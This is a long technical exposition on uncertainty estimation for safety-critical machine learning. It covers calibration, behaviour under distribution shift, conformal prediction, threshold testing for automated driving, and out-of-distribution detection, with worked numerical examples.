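A component with an expected calibration error of zero can still have confidence scores that don't help in deciding which outputs to trust. For example, two detectors might each read 900 of 1,000 signs correctly. Detector A gives every reading a confidence of 0.90. Detector B gives 800 readings a confidence of 0.99, of which 792 are right, and 200 readings a confidence of 0.54, of which 108 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the car can slow down for only 200 signs, it can use B's confidence scores to choose the 200 that include 92 of the 100 errors. With A, it has to choose signs at random and will find about 20 errors.

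Proper scoring rules do distinguish the two detectors. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, with 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

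which is lowest when p = q. Detector A scores 0.090 and detector B 0.058, where lower is better. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give a decomposition that explains the difference. The score equals the overall variability of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating likely successes from likely failures. The variability is 0.090 for both detectors and the penalty is zero, but B earns a reward of 0.032.

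The other common proper rule, negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability the component gave to the true answer. It penalises confident errors heavily. A component that gave the true class a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5.

Developers often correct miscalibration after training by temperature scaling. They divide all the scores by a constant T before applying softmax, and choose T using images kept out of training. With T = 2, the stop sign's confidence of 0.936 falls to 0.736. This can correct confidence on average, but with two classes it never changes which readings rank as more certain than others, and it would leave detector A as uninformative as before. Rabanser found more generally that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors, which are what matter when a system must decide whether to reject a single output. Rabanser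 also showed that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors while keeping its accuracy high, which is a concern for anyone who buys a component from a supplier.

Calibration measured over a whole test set, like accuracy, can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose a detector always gives a confidence of 0.95. It is right 95.35 percent of the time in common conditions, which make up 99 percent of the images, and 60 percent of the time in a rare one. Its overall ECE is almost zero, but its confidence in the rare condition is 35 percentage points too high.

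Measuring the ECE separately for each condition again raises the problem of scarce data. A perfectly calibrated detector with a confidence of 0.9 on each of 40 independent images would show an average ECE of nearly 0.04 by chance alone. High confidence levels are even harder to verify. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a medical system that is required not to label regions of a scan unless it is 99.5 percent certain. By the rule of three, checking that such outputs fail at most 0.5 percent of the time takes about 600 independent cases without an error, all at that confidence level and in the condition of interest.

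### Calibration under distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They distorted test photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes) in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. As the distortions grew stronger, the classifiers became less accurate and less well calibrated. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and mildly distorted images, but its ECE rose significantly under stronger distortion, because the temperature is a constant chosen on clean images and is not adjusted for distorted ones.

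Ensembles performed best on the heavily distorted photographs. Most of the gain came from the first five members. Doubling the width of a single network brought no comparable benefit, so extra capacity does not explain the improvement. No method was best in every test. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on unshifted images but the best Brier score under strong shift. Most of the methods also made confident predictions when the digit classifiers received images that were not digits.

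Those experiments used networks from the mid-2010s, which were typically overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) repeated them with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three image models from 2021 and 2022 with more extensive pretraining, and found these models underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 percent of the photographs correctly with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8 percent and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. As distortion increased, the ECE of the newer models fell.

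Much of this apparent robustness comes from two errors cancelling. Hekler and colleagues found that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in both newer and older models, though less in the newer ones. ConvNeXt's figures imply an average confidence of around 77 percent on clean images, below its accuracy. If fog cut its accuracy to 77 percent and left its confidence unchanged, its ECE could drop to zero despite many more mistakes. Temperature scaling on clean images removes this initial underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the effect of shift. Scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two strongest levels of distortion, compared with no correction.

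The models' advantage on ImageNet did not carry over to medical images either. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the models on photographs of skin lesions and distorted the test images, calibration error again rose with classification error. They attribute the advantage on ImageNet to pretraining on large amounts of similar data, which most safety-critical projects do not have.

Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes in data, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration under natural changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*: new hospitals, scanners, laboratory stains and camera locations. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Classifiers that started from foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, were consistently better calibrated under these changes than classifiers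 trained from scratch. Ensembles improved calibration in both groups, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated overall.

Roschewitz and colleagues found a simple way to improve the calibration of single models under shift. They added unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to choose the temperature, about one texture for every ten ordinary images. This helped even for mammograms, which look nothing like the textures, but it often made the calibration of ensembles worse. Better calibration under shift also frequently came with worse calibration in normal conditions, so an engineer has to decide which matters more for the system.

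Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report the bleakest results, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, on four satellite and aerial classification tasks. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features. On clean images, the average ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

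| Corruption | Accuracy at level 3 | Accuracy at level 5 | ECE at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.04 on average |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.47 | below 0.2 for 13 of 16 encoders |
| Cloud and shadow | 0.34 | 0.15 | above 0.2 for 15 of 16 encoders |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.08 | above 0.6 for 7 of 16 encoders |

Accuracy was low under level 5 cloud, as expected when cloud covers the entire image. More worryingly, confidence did not fall with it. The ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly all of it overconfidence. Temperature scaling changed almost nothing. A Gaussian-process classifier, which outputs a distribution over possible predictions, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images.

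Discarding the least confident 10 percent of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images. Under severe corruption it gave no benefit, and for the most overconfident encoders it lowered accuracy. Clean tests also did not help in choosing an encoder, because the ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to the ranking under level 3 cloud (correlation 0.07).

Encoders pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesise that the satellite encoders' features change too little when the image deteriorates, which leaves the classifier with no signal for lowering its confidence. One encoder, Panopticon, contradicts a simple version of this explanation because its features also changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all.

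The satellite results do not overturn the case for ensembles, because Lehmann and colleagues' ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on one fixed encoder. All five received the same features, and linear classifiers trained on the same data tend to reach similar solutions. Ovadia and colleagues trained whole networks separately, and Roschewitz and colleagues combined different networks. The satellite experiment is better evidence about the common shortcut of training only a small classifier on an off-the-shelf pretrained encoder.

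The direction of the calibration error now also varies by model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw outputs of CLIP and SigLIP, two foundation models that match images to text, are nearly uniform across classes, so their confidence is far too low, while a model trained for the specific task tends to become overconfident under shift. An engineer can therefore no longer assume that an uncorrected network is overconfident. Newer benchmarks still support the 2019 finding that a correction fitted to clean data fails under strong shift.

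### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

The entropy split is mathematically correct, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that its terms do not measure what their names suggest. A model that has learned nothing about a yes-or-no question could be represented by an ensemble whose members' predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One would expect this ensemble to have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, but the formula gives it only 0.28 bits. An ensemble in which half the members output 0 and half output 1 gets the maximum of 1 bit.

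The aleatoric term has a similar defect. It is the average entropy of the members' outputs, so it depends on what the members have learned. In the table above, the confidently wrong ensemble has 0.29 bits of "aleatoric" uncertainty about an image that may be clear to a person. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that as long as epistemic uncertainty remains, a model's estimate of the randomness in the data is also unreliable, by an unknown amount.

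*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reviews experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were almost perfectly correlated. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposedly an epistemic task. The epistemic estimates were just as good as the aleatoric ones at predicting disagreement between human annotators, which is supposedly aleatoric. The paper recommends choosing an estimator for a practical task, such as deciding when to abstain, without insisting on calling it aleatoric or epistemic.

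A further objection to evidential networks is that each training image has a class label, but nobody can label it with the correct amount of evidence. Suppose there are two classes, and the network outputs a beta distribution, with parameters a and b, over the probability of the correct one. If the training loss depends only on the mean of that distribution, a / (a + b), then parameters of 2 and 2 give the same loss as 200 and 200, though the smaller pair represents near ignorance of the probability and the larger pair near certainty that it is one half.

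Developers can also average the ordinary log loss over the beta distribution. This loss is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point, so training pushes the evidence up without limit, however few images there are. Adding a penalty limits the evidence, but the uncertainty value then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as the data.

Later designs supply the missing information in another way. Posterior networks, which Gillis and Trappenberg list among the evidential methods, tie the evidence to how densely the training data fill the region around an input. Evidence then falls in sparse regions by construction, provided the density estimate is sound, but density is hard to estimate for images. An evidential value may rank outputs usefully even if it does not measure evidence, but a developer who relies on the ranking has to test it in the conditions that matter.

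Researchers have responded to the wider criticism with new designs and better tests. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a network to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty. The epistemic part learns to predict errors that the model could reduce, and the aleatoric part learns from persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks with ambiguous labels, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without hurting accuracy. The aleatoric estimate followed disagreement between annotators, while the epistemic estimate responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data. The design needs labels that reveal ambiguity, for example from several annotators per image, and a project with only one label per image cannot use that source.

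*Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) proposes identifying epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data where uncertainty is high, retraining the model, and treating any uncertainty that shrinks as epistemic. This is close to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, and it suits a simulator that can generate more cases on request. It is harder to apply to rare road conditions, where the uncertainty comes from a lack of the data the method requires.

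Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can have low correlation and still be wrong, so *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tests whether each estimate stays constant when the experimenter changes only the other kind of uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, release 13 partly synthetic data sets for which they can calculate the true values. They also note that the field has no universally accepted definition of the two kinds, so whether a method passes can depend on the definition used.

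Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty hardly matters for a fallback that slows the car, since either kind is a reason to slow down. It matters much more if a developer wants to cite low epistemic uncertainty as evidence that the training data cover a condition. That inference is unsafe even with a perfect formula for separating the two, because two ensemble members can both be confident and wrong.

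### Language-model components

A language model generates text in small units called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option works like a classifier's confidence, so the same calibration measures apply. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) measures calibration under shift by fine-tuning Llama3-8B, an openly available model, on easy school science questions and testing it on harder science questions and common-sense questions. The paper reports that its training method keeps the model well calibrated on the new questions. In a companion test on distorted photographs, the method had a lower ECE than most, but not all, of the alternatives.

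Uncertainty is harder to quantify for free text, because the probability of a sentence reflects uncertainty about both the facts and the wording. "Close valve 12" and "Valve 12 should be shut" mean the same thing, but the probability of that answer is split between them, so each can have a low probability even if the model almost always names valve 12.

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "90 percent sure". This takes little extra computation and works even if the supplier does not reveal the token probabilities. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nothing in the generation process ties it to how often such answers are correct. The developer has to check it, as with a classifier, by collecting many answers with a stated confidence of 90 percent and counting how many are right. The result holds for that type of question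 and that phrasing of the request.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so differences in wording do not count as uncertainty. The developer samples several answers to the same question, uses another model to judge which of them mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose an assistant in a plant control room generates ten answers to a question about isolating a pump. Seven answers name valve 12, two name valve 14 and one names valve 21, giving a semantic entropy of 1.16 bits. If all ten named valve 12 in different wordings, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over the exact wordings would be 3.3 bits. The method requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing them, and any mistake in judging whether two answers agree distorts the result.

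The spread in answers may also come from an ambiguous question. If the plant has two pumps of the same type, valve 12 and valve 14 could both be correct. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of the question and compares the answers. Differences between the answers to these versions suggest that the question is ambiguous, in which case the operator can rephrase it. Uncertainty that remains after clarification suggests that the model is the source. The method varies the input instead of the weights because training several large language models, as a deep ensemble requires, is usually far too expensive.

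Sampling cannot expose an error that the model repeats in every sample. If the plant renumbered its valves after the model's training data were collected, all ten answers may name the old valve, which would make the semantic entropy zero.

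## Error limits with a statistical guarantee

A classifier with a confidence of 0.9 may be right far less than 90% of the time, and temperature scaling on clean images does not prevent this under heavy distortion. Conformal prediction takes any such uncertainty value, however inaccurate, and produces a set of possible answers. The engineer chooses the coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. The method assumes nothing about the network and makes only one assumption about the data, which unusual conditions tend to violate.

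### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to carry it out. The engineer chooses an error rate α and sets aside a calibration set of n labelled images that were not used in training. The procedure then has three steps.

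1. Compute a score for each calibration image that is high when the model is badly wrong. For a classifier, this can be one minus the softmax probability of the true class.
2. Sort the scores and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new image, compute the score that each class would have if it were the true one, and output every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

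With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a softmax probability of at least 0.15. For the stop sign with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the set contains only "stop". For a snow-covered sign with probabilities of 0.48 for "30" and 0.45 for "80", the set contains both, and the planning software can obey the lower limit.

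The guarantee can be proved by ranking the new image's score, computed with its true class, together with the 999 calibration scores. If all 1,000 images come from the same source in no particular order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is among the lowest 900 with probability 0.9, and in that case the set contains the true class. If no two scores are equal, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is between 90 and 90.1 percent here.

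This argument relies on the assumption that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Images drawn independently from one distribution satisfy this assumption. It fails for a foggy image if all the calibration images show clear weather, and for a frame from a new drive if the calibration frames all come from a few earlier drives.

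The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even if the scores were random noise, the sets would reach the required coverage, but only by containing a large random selection of classes. A better model gives smaller sets at the same coverage. The procedure also works for numerical outputs, where the score is the size of the error and the result is an interval from the prediction minus the threshold to the prediction plus the threshold.

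The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage an engineer gets from a single set may be higher or lower. With about 1,000 calibration images, coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 percent. With 40 images, about one calibration set in twenty would give coverage below 82 percent. If the calibration set is very small, the rank in step 2 exceeds n, the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every class. To avoid this, the calibration set needs at least 9 images for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001.

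### Why coverage can fail in fog

Suppose fog makes up 5 percent of the inputs. If coverage is 33 percent in fog and 93 percent elsewhere, overall coverage is

0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.90.

The guarantee holds on average, but in fog the set omits the true answer two times out of three. An engineer would prefer 90 percent coverage for every individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. It restates a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman for numerical outputs. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

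A camera almost never records the same image twice, so the calibration set contains no other copy of a given image, and the engineer has to infer its likely error from similar ones. Without an assumption that similar inputs behave similarly, the relation between input and output could change abruptly at this image, and only an infinitely wide interval would cover every possibility. Statisticians who assume a smooth relation can approach the desired coverage as the data set grows, but this gives no guarantee for a finite data set.

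Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker requirement: 90 percent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. A crude way to meet it is to require overall coverage of 1 − αδ, which is 99.5 percent for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all the errors fell in the 5 percent of inputs with fog, the error rate there would be at most 0.5 / 5 = 10 percent. However, this makes the intervals much wider for all inputs. They proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to guarantee this coverage for every possible subgroup of that size. The remaining option is to guarantee it only for a limited list of subgroups.

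### Partial remedies

An engineer can calibrate separately for each condition. A threshold computed only from fog images gives 90 percent coverage in fog. The engineer must choose the conditions in advance and collect calibration images in each, and the car must recognise the condition during operation to use the right threshold. With 9 fog images, the minimum for 90 percent coverage, the threshold is the worst score among them, and the prediction sets may be too large to use.

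If engineers calibrate by class instead of by weather, the system does not need to recognise the group during operation. In the version described by Angelopoulos and Bates, the procedure tests each candidate label against that label's threshold. An engineer can then ensure that at least 90 percent of stop signs get a set that includes "stop", even if stop signs are rare among the calibration images. Coverage can still be much lower for snow-covered stop signs.

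Another remedy adapts calibration data from one mixture of conditions to a different mixture. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by the ratio

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_cal(x),

where the two terms are the probability densities of the input in use and in calibration. If fog rises from 5 to 50 percent of the inputs, every fog image gets a weight of 10 and every other image about 0.53. The threshold becomes the score at which the running total of the weights reaches 90 percent. The new image also counts in the total, with its own weight and an infinite score, so an image with a large enough weight gets a set that contains every class.

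The engineer has to know this ratio or estimate it accurately. A fog label makes that easy in the example, but estimating a ratio of densities from raw images is much harder. The relation between inputs and labels must also stay the same, so the method does not cover a change in the meaning of a sign. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the further condition that inputs that can occur in use must also be possible under the calibration distribution. If the developers recorded all their calibration images in clear weather, weighting cannot make up for the missing images of fog.

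Weighting also reduces the amount of information in the calibration set. In the example, 1,000 weighted images, 50 of them in fog, carry about as much information as 190 unweighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)² / Σw². The reduction is even larger for some guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of inputs is about 21 times as likely in use as in calibration. Any bound that scales with this largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

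If the engineer does not know how the data have changed, it is still possible to limit the damage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data. Let tᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the new example, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the examples are independent, then

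loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ(2tᵢ − tᵢ²) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

With equal weights and a distance of 0.05, coverage falls by at most about 10 percentage points, so a 90 percent target still guarantees about 80 percent. With a distance of 0.5, the guarantee drops to about 15 percent. The distributions of clear images and images in dense fog barely overlap, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

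A tighter version of the bound compares the distributions of the scores instead of the images, which helps if the model errs about as much in both conditions. But computing scores takes labelled examples from the new condition, and an engineer who has those can calibrate on them directly. The weighted method suits gradual change better. On data on Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90 percent coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to the target. Giving more weight to recent data could also help as a lens slowly wears, but it would hardly help when a car first encounters fog.

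### Uses in aviation and rail

Aircraft makers are studying cameras that find the runway during landing. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) examines a system in which a detector draws a box around the runway, and later stages locate the runway's corners inside the box and compute the aircraft's position. The box therefore has to contain the whole runway. Two YOLO detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 percent on the usual precision measure, which rewards overlap. When the measure also required the box to contain the entire runway, the scores were 0.8 and 1.3 percent.

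Zouzou and colleagues used calibration images to measure how far each side of the box fell short, then moved the sides outwards. They gave each side a quarter of the allowed error rate, α, so the four together could not exceed it. With α = 0.3, each side moved 7 to 12 pixels on average, depending on the detector and the enlargement method, for boxes roughly 190 to 200 pixels across. Between 73.9 and 77.1 percent of the enlarged boxes contained the runway, above the 70 percent target, and the stricter precision score rose to between 53 and 57 percent.

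A 70 percent target is enough to demonstrate the method but far too low for a landing system. At α = 0.001, each side of the box would need an error rate of 0.00025 and at least 3,999 calibration images, more than the 2,315 images in the whole test set. The coverage figure also includes only boxes the detector drew, so it leaves out any runway the detector missed entirely. Zouzou and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the calibration data matching the conditions of use.

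In rail, *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) applies conformal prediction to track circuits, which detect whether a train occupies a section of track. It sets α at 1 percent. A set with one label gives maintenance staff a single diagnosis, and a larger set narrows down the failure types to check. The 99 percent guarantee assumes independent data from one distribution. It does not cover new kinds of failure, because the sets can contain only the failure types that the developers listed.

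For a detector, the share of people or signals it misses is often a more useful quantity to limit than coverage. Conformal risk control limits the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the output becomes more cautious. To keep the average share of missed objects below α, the engineer lowers the detector's confidence threshold until the average on n calibration images is at most α − (1 − α)/n. With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this limit is 0.0991. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to object detectors, which perform two tasks in sequence and need a parameter for each.

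### Learn then Test

Some losses do not fall steadily as the output becomes more cautious. Suppose a car ignores detections with high uncertainty, and the engineer wants to limit the share of wrong detections among those it accepts. A stricter threshold can remove a correct detection and keep a wrong one, which raises that share. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method for such cases that treats the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests.

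The engineer lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the data and chooses a limit α on the error rate and an error probability δ. For each candidate tested, the engineer calculates a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing results this good if the true error rate exceeded α. The candidate passes if its p-value is at most δ. The engineer tests the candidates from strictest to most permissive, stops at the first failure and selects the last one that passed.

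With this order, the selected threshold meets the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, however many candidates there are. The procedure can select a threshold whose error rate is too high only if at least one such candidate passes. The first such candidate in the list passes with probability at most δ, and if it fails, the procedure never reaches the others. As in conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only for data from the same distribution as the test results. The test results must also be independent.

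For n independent results between 0 and 1 with an observed average v below α, one valid p-value is

exp(−n × h), where h = v ln(v/α) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − α)).

Suppose the limit is 10 percent and the observed average is 7 percent. With 1,000 results, the p-value is 0.004, so the threshold passes at δ = 0.05. With only 100 results, the same average gives a p-value of 0.58, so the threshold does not pass.

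### Moving a threshold to another condition

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tested whether a threshold selected in one condition still meets its error limit in another. The study used car detection with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its question comes from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by a function's limitations, which requires developers to evaluate conditions that can trigger hazardous behaviour.

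They trained a deep ensemble of four PointPillars networks on each of two driving data sets, KITTI and nuScenes, and kept a detection only if at least three members produced it. They gave each detection two uncertainty values. The spatial value rises as the members disagree about the box's position and size, and the existence value rises as their average confidence falls. They counted a detection as correct if it overlapped enough with a car that annotators had marked.

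The tested error rate was the share of accepted detections that were wrong in each frame, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung set limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent, with δ = 0.05, and added exploratory limits of 5 and 10 percent to find out where the test could reach a decision. They fixed all of these before computing any results.

They compared three pairs of conditions, in both directions:

- near and far detections, divided at the median distance, which was about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes
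- clear and rainy daylight scenes on nuScenes
- KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector.

For each transfer, they used Learn then Test to select a threshold in the original condition and applied it unchanged to separate data from the other condition. They then calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate on that data. The threshold met the limit if the whole interval lay at or below it, and exceeded the limit if the whole interval lay above it. Otherwise the result was undecided. They repeated the procedure with five random divisions of the data.

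Counting each frame as an independent result gave a decision for 168 of 240 transfers. Only the transfer of the spatial-value threshold from nuScenes to KITTI exceeded the 1 percent limit in all five divisions. Two transfers between near and far exceeded it in some divisions, and no transfer into rain exceeded it in any. Thresholds moved into rain or far distance exceeded the exploratory 10 percent limit in at least four of the five divisions, for at least one of the two uncertainty values. Moving thresholds in the opposite directions was safe in every division.

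The transferred thresholds that met the 1 percent limit also rejected most of the correct detections, keeping at most 29 percent and sometimes almost none. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so a threshold that rejects nearly everything meets any limit. Thresholds selected in the condition of use kept a median of at most 33 percent of correct detections, so the transfer is not the main cause of the loss. The 29 percent also does not count cars that the ensemble missed. On nuScenes, the ensemble found only 40 percent of the annotated cars, so keeping 29 percent of those would leave the planning software with roughly one car in nine. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second limit, on missed objects.

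### A separation score that did not fall in rain

Developers often judge an uncertainty value by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the measure that Wong and colleagues used for the sepsis model. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Patel and Jung checked whether a fall in AUROC would have revealed the transfers that exceeded their limits.

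| Transfer | Uncertainty value | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 0.34 to 0.76 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 0.19 to 0.51 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 0.35 to 0.55 |

AUROC fell with distance. It did not fall in rain, although the error rate of the threshold selected at the 10 percent limit rose from 9 to 17 percent. One reason is that AUROC does not depend on the share of detections that are wrong. For example, a threshold might accept 40 percent of correct detections and 10 percent of wrong ones, both with and without rain. If the share of wrong detections rises from 33 to 42 percent, as it did in rain, their share among accepted detections rises from 11 to 15 percent with no change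 in AUROC. In the experiment, wrong detections were also distributed differently across frames, which further raised the average error rate per frame.

The uncertainty value separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but its scale shifted. The median spatial value of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. The threshold from nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25 percent of wrong detections instead of 8 percent. The detector differed as well as the data, so this comparison does not show what would happen to one detector in a new city. The rain comparison is also confounded, because the rainy scenes differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. Its AUROC figures come from one split of the data, with only 24 rainy scenes in total, and have no confidence intervals.

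### How many recordings it takes

The frame counts overstate the evidence because consecutive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show many of the same cars from almost the same position. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the evaluation with each recorded sequence as one independent unit, an analysis they added after fixing the original plan. Only 5 of 240 transfers then gave a decision, and all five were on nuScenes and met the exploratory 10 percent limit. No transfer was shown to exceed any limit, so the data cannot confirm the failures in rain and at far distance at the stated error probability, and these failures should be read as warnings.

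A 1 percent limit requires at least 299 independent sequences to select a threshold and another 368 to test it under the zero-failure bound, with no wrong detections among those accepted. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences. After the division into parts, each part held 9 to 12 rainy sequences, too few even for the 10 percent limit, which requires at least 29 to select a threshold. Collecting 667 rainy sequences would take about 4,200 recordings if rain were as frequent as in that validation set, unless the developers deliberately drove in rain.

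Counting whole sequences may be too strict, because 40 frames from one drive contain more information than a single frame. In one division of the data, the part used to select thresholds had 392 rainy frames. If the correlation between frames of the same sequence were 0.1, these would count as about 80 independent frames after the correction for grouped data. That would be enough to attempt the 10 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit. Nobody has measured the correlation for these data, though Patel and Jung plan to estimate it. Learn then Test also gives no formal guarantee for such an adjusted count.

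If a threshold exceeds its limit in rain, they suggest that the developer select a different threshold for rain, restrict the ODD, or add protection elsewhere in the vehicle. The developer could also use a single threshold that passes the selection test in every condition. In the tests for near and far distance, such a threshold never exceeded its limit, though it kept fewer correct detections at near distance. Separate thresholds can keep more correct detections, but using one for rain requires the car to detect rain, and the developer has to count rain-detection errors towards the overall limit.

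## Recognising inputs the model was not prepared for

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that differ from the data used to build a model, so that the system can switch to a stricter threshold, slow down, hand over control or discard the output.

### Four questions about one image

An engineer can ask four questions about an image from the sign detector's camera: is it unlike the training data, is the car outside its ODD, will the detector misread the sign, and would misreading it be hazardous? Papers on OOD detection often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the others. The invented cases below, for a car built for Europe, show how the answers can differ.

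| Image | Unlike the training data? | Outside the ODD? | Misread? | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign in front of a bright mural | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chinese speed-limit sign that looks like a European one | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary-looking stop sign that training failed to capture | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snow-covered speed-limit sign, with the limit also in the car's map | Yes | No | Yes | No |

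Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, use the term "model scope" for the set of inputs on which a model is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) the correct answer. This set belongs to one particular model, and retraining changes it. The ODD belongs to the system, and engineers write it down.

There is no clear boundary between inputs that are like the training data and inputs that are unlike it. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10 and found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the original images to 80.4 percent at twice the brightness, 55.2 percent at three times and 37.9 percent at four times. These figures don't show at what brightness an image becomes out-of-distribution (OOD).

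Some differences from the training data are irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues cite the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings can make its network highly uncertain, although the colour of a ceiling has no bearing on whether the robot will hit anything.

### How a detector scores an image

Most detectors reduce an image to one number and flag the image if that number crosses a threshold.

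The simplest detectors use the model's output, for example by flagging every image whose highest softmax probability is low. But softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, not on their overall level. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.936, and so do scores of 1, −2 and −3. The energy score, which is log Σ exp(z_k) for class scores z_k, up to a change of sign, also reflects the level. It is 5.07 in the first case and 1.07 in the second, so a detector can use it to flag an image with weak evidence for every class.

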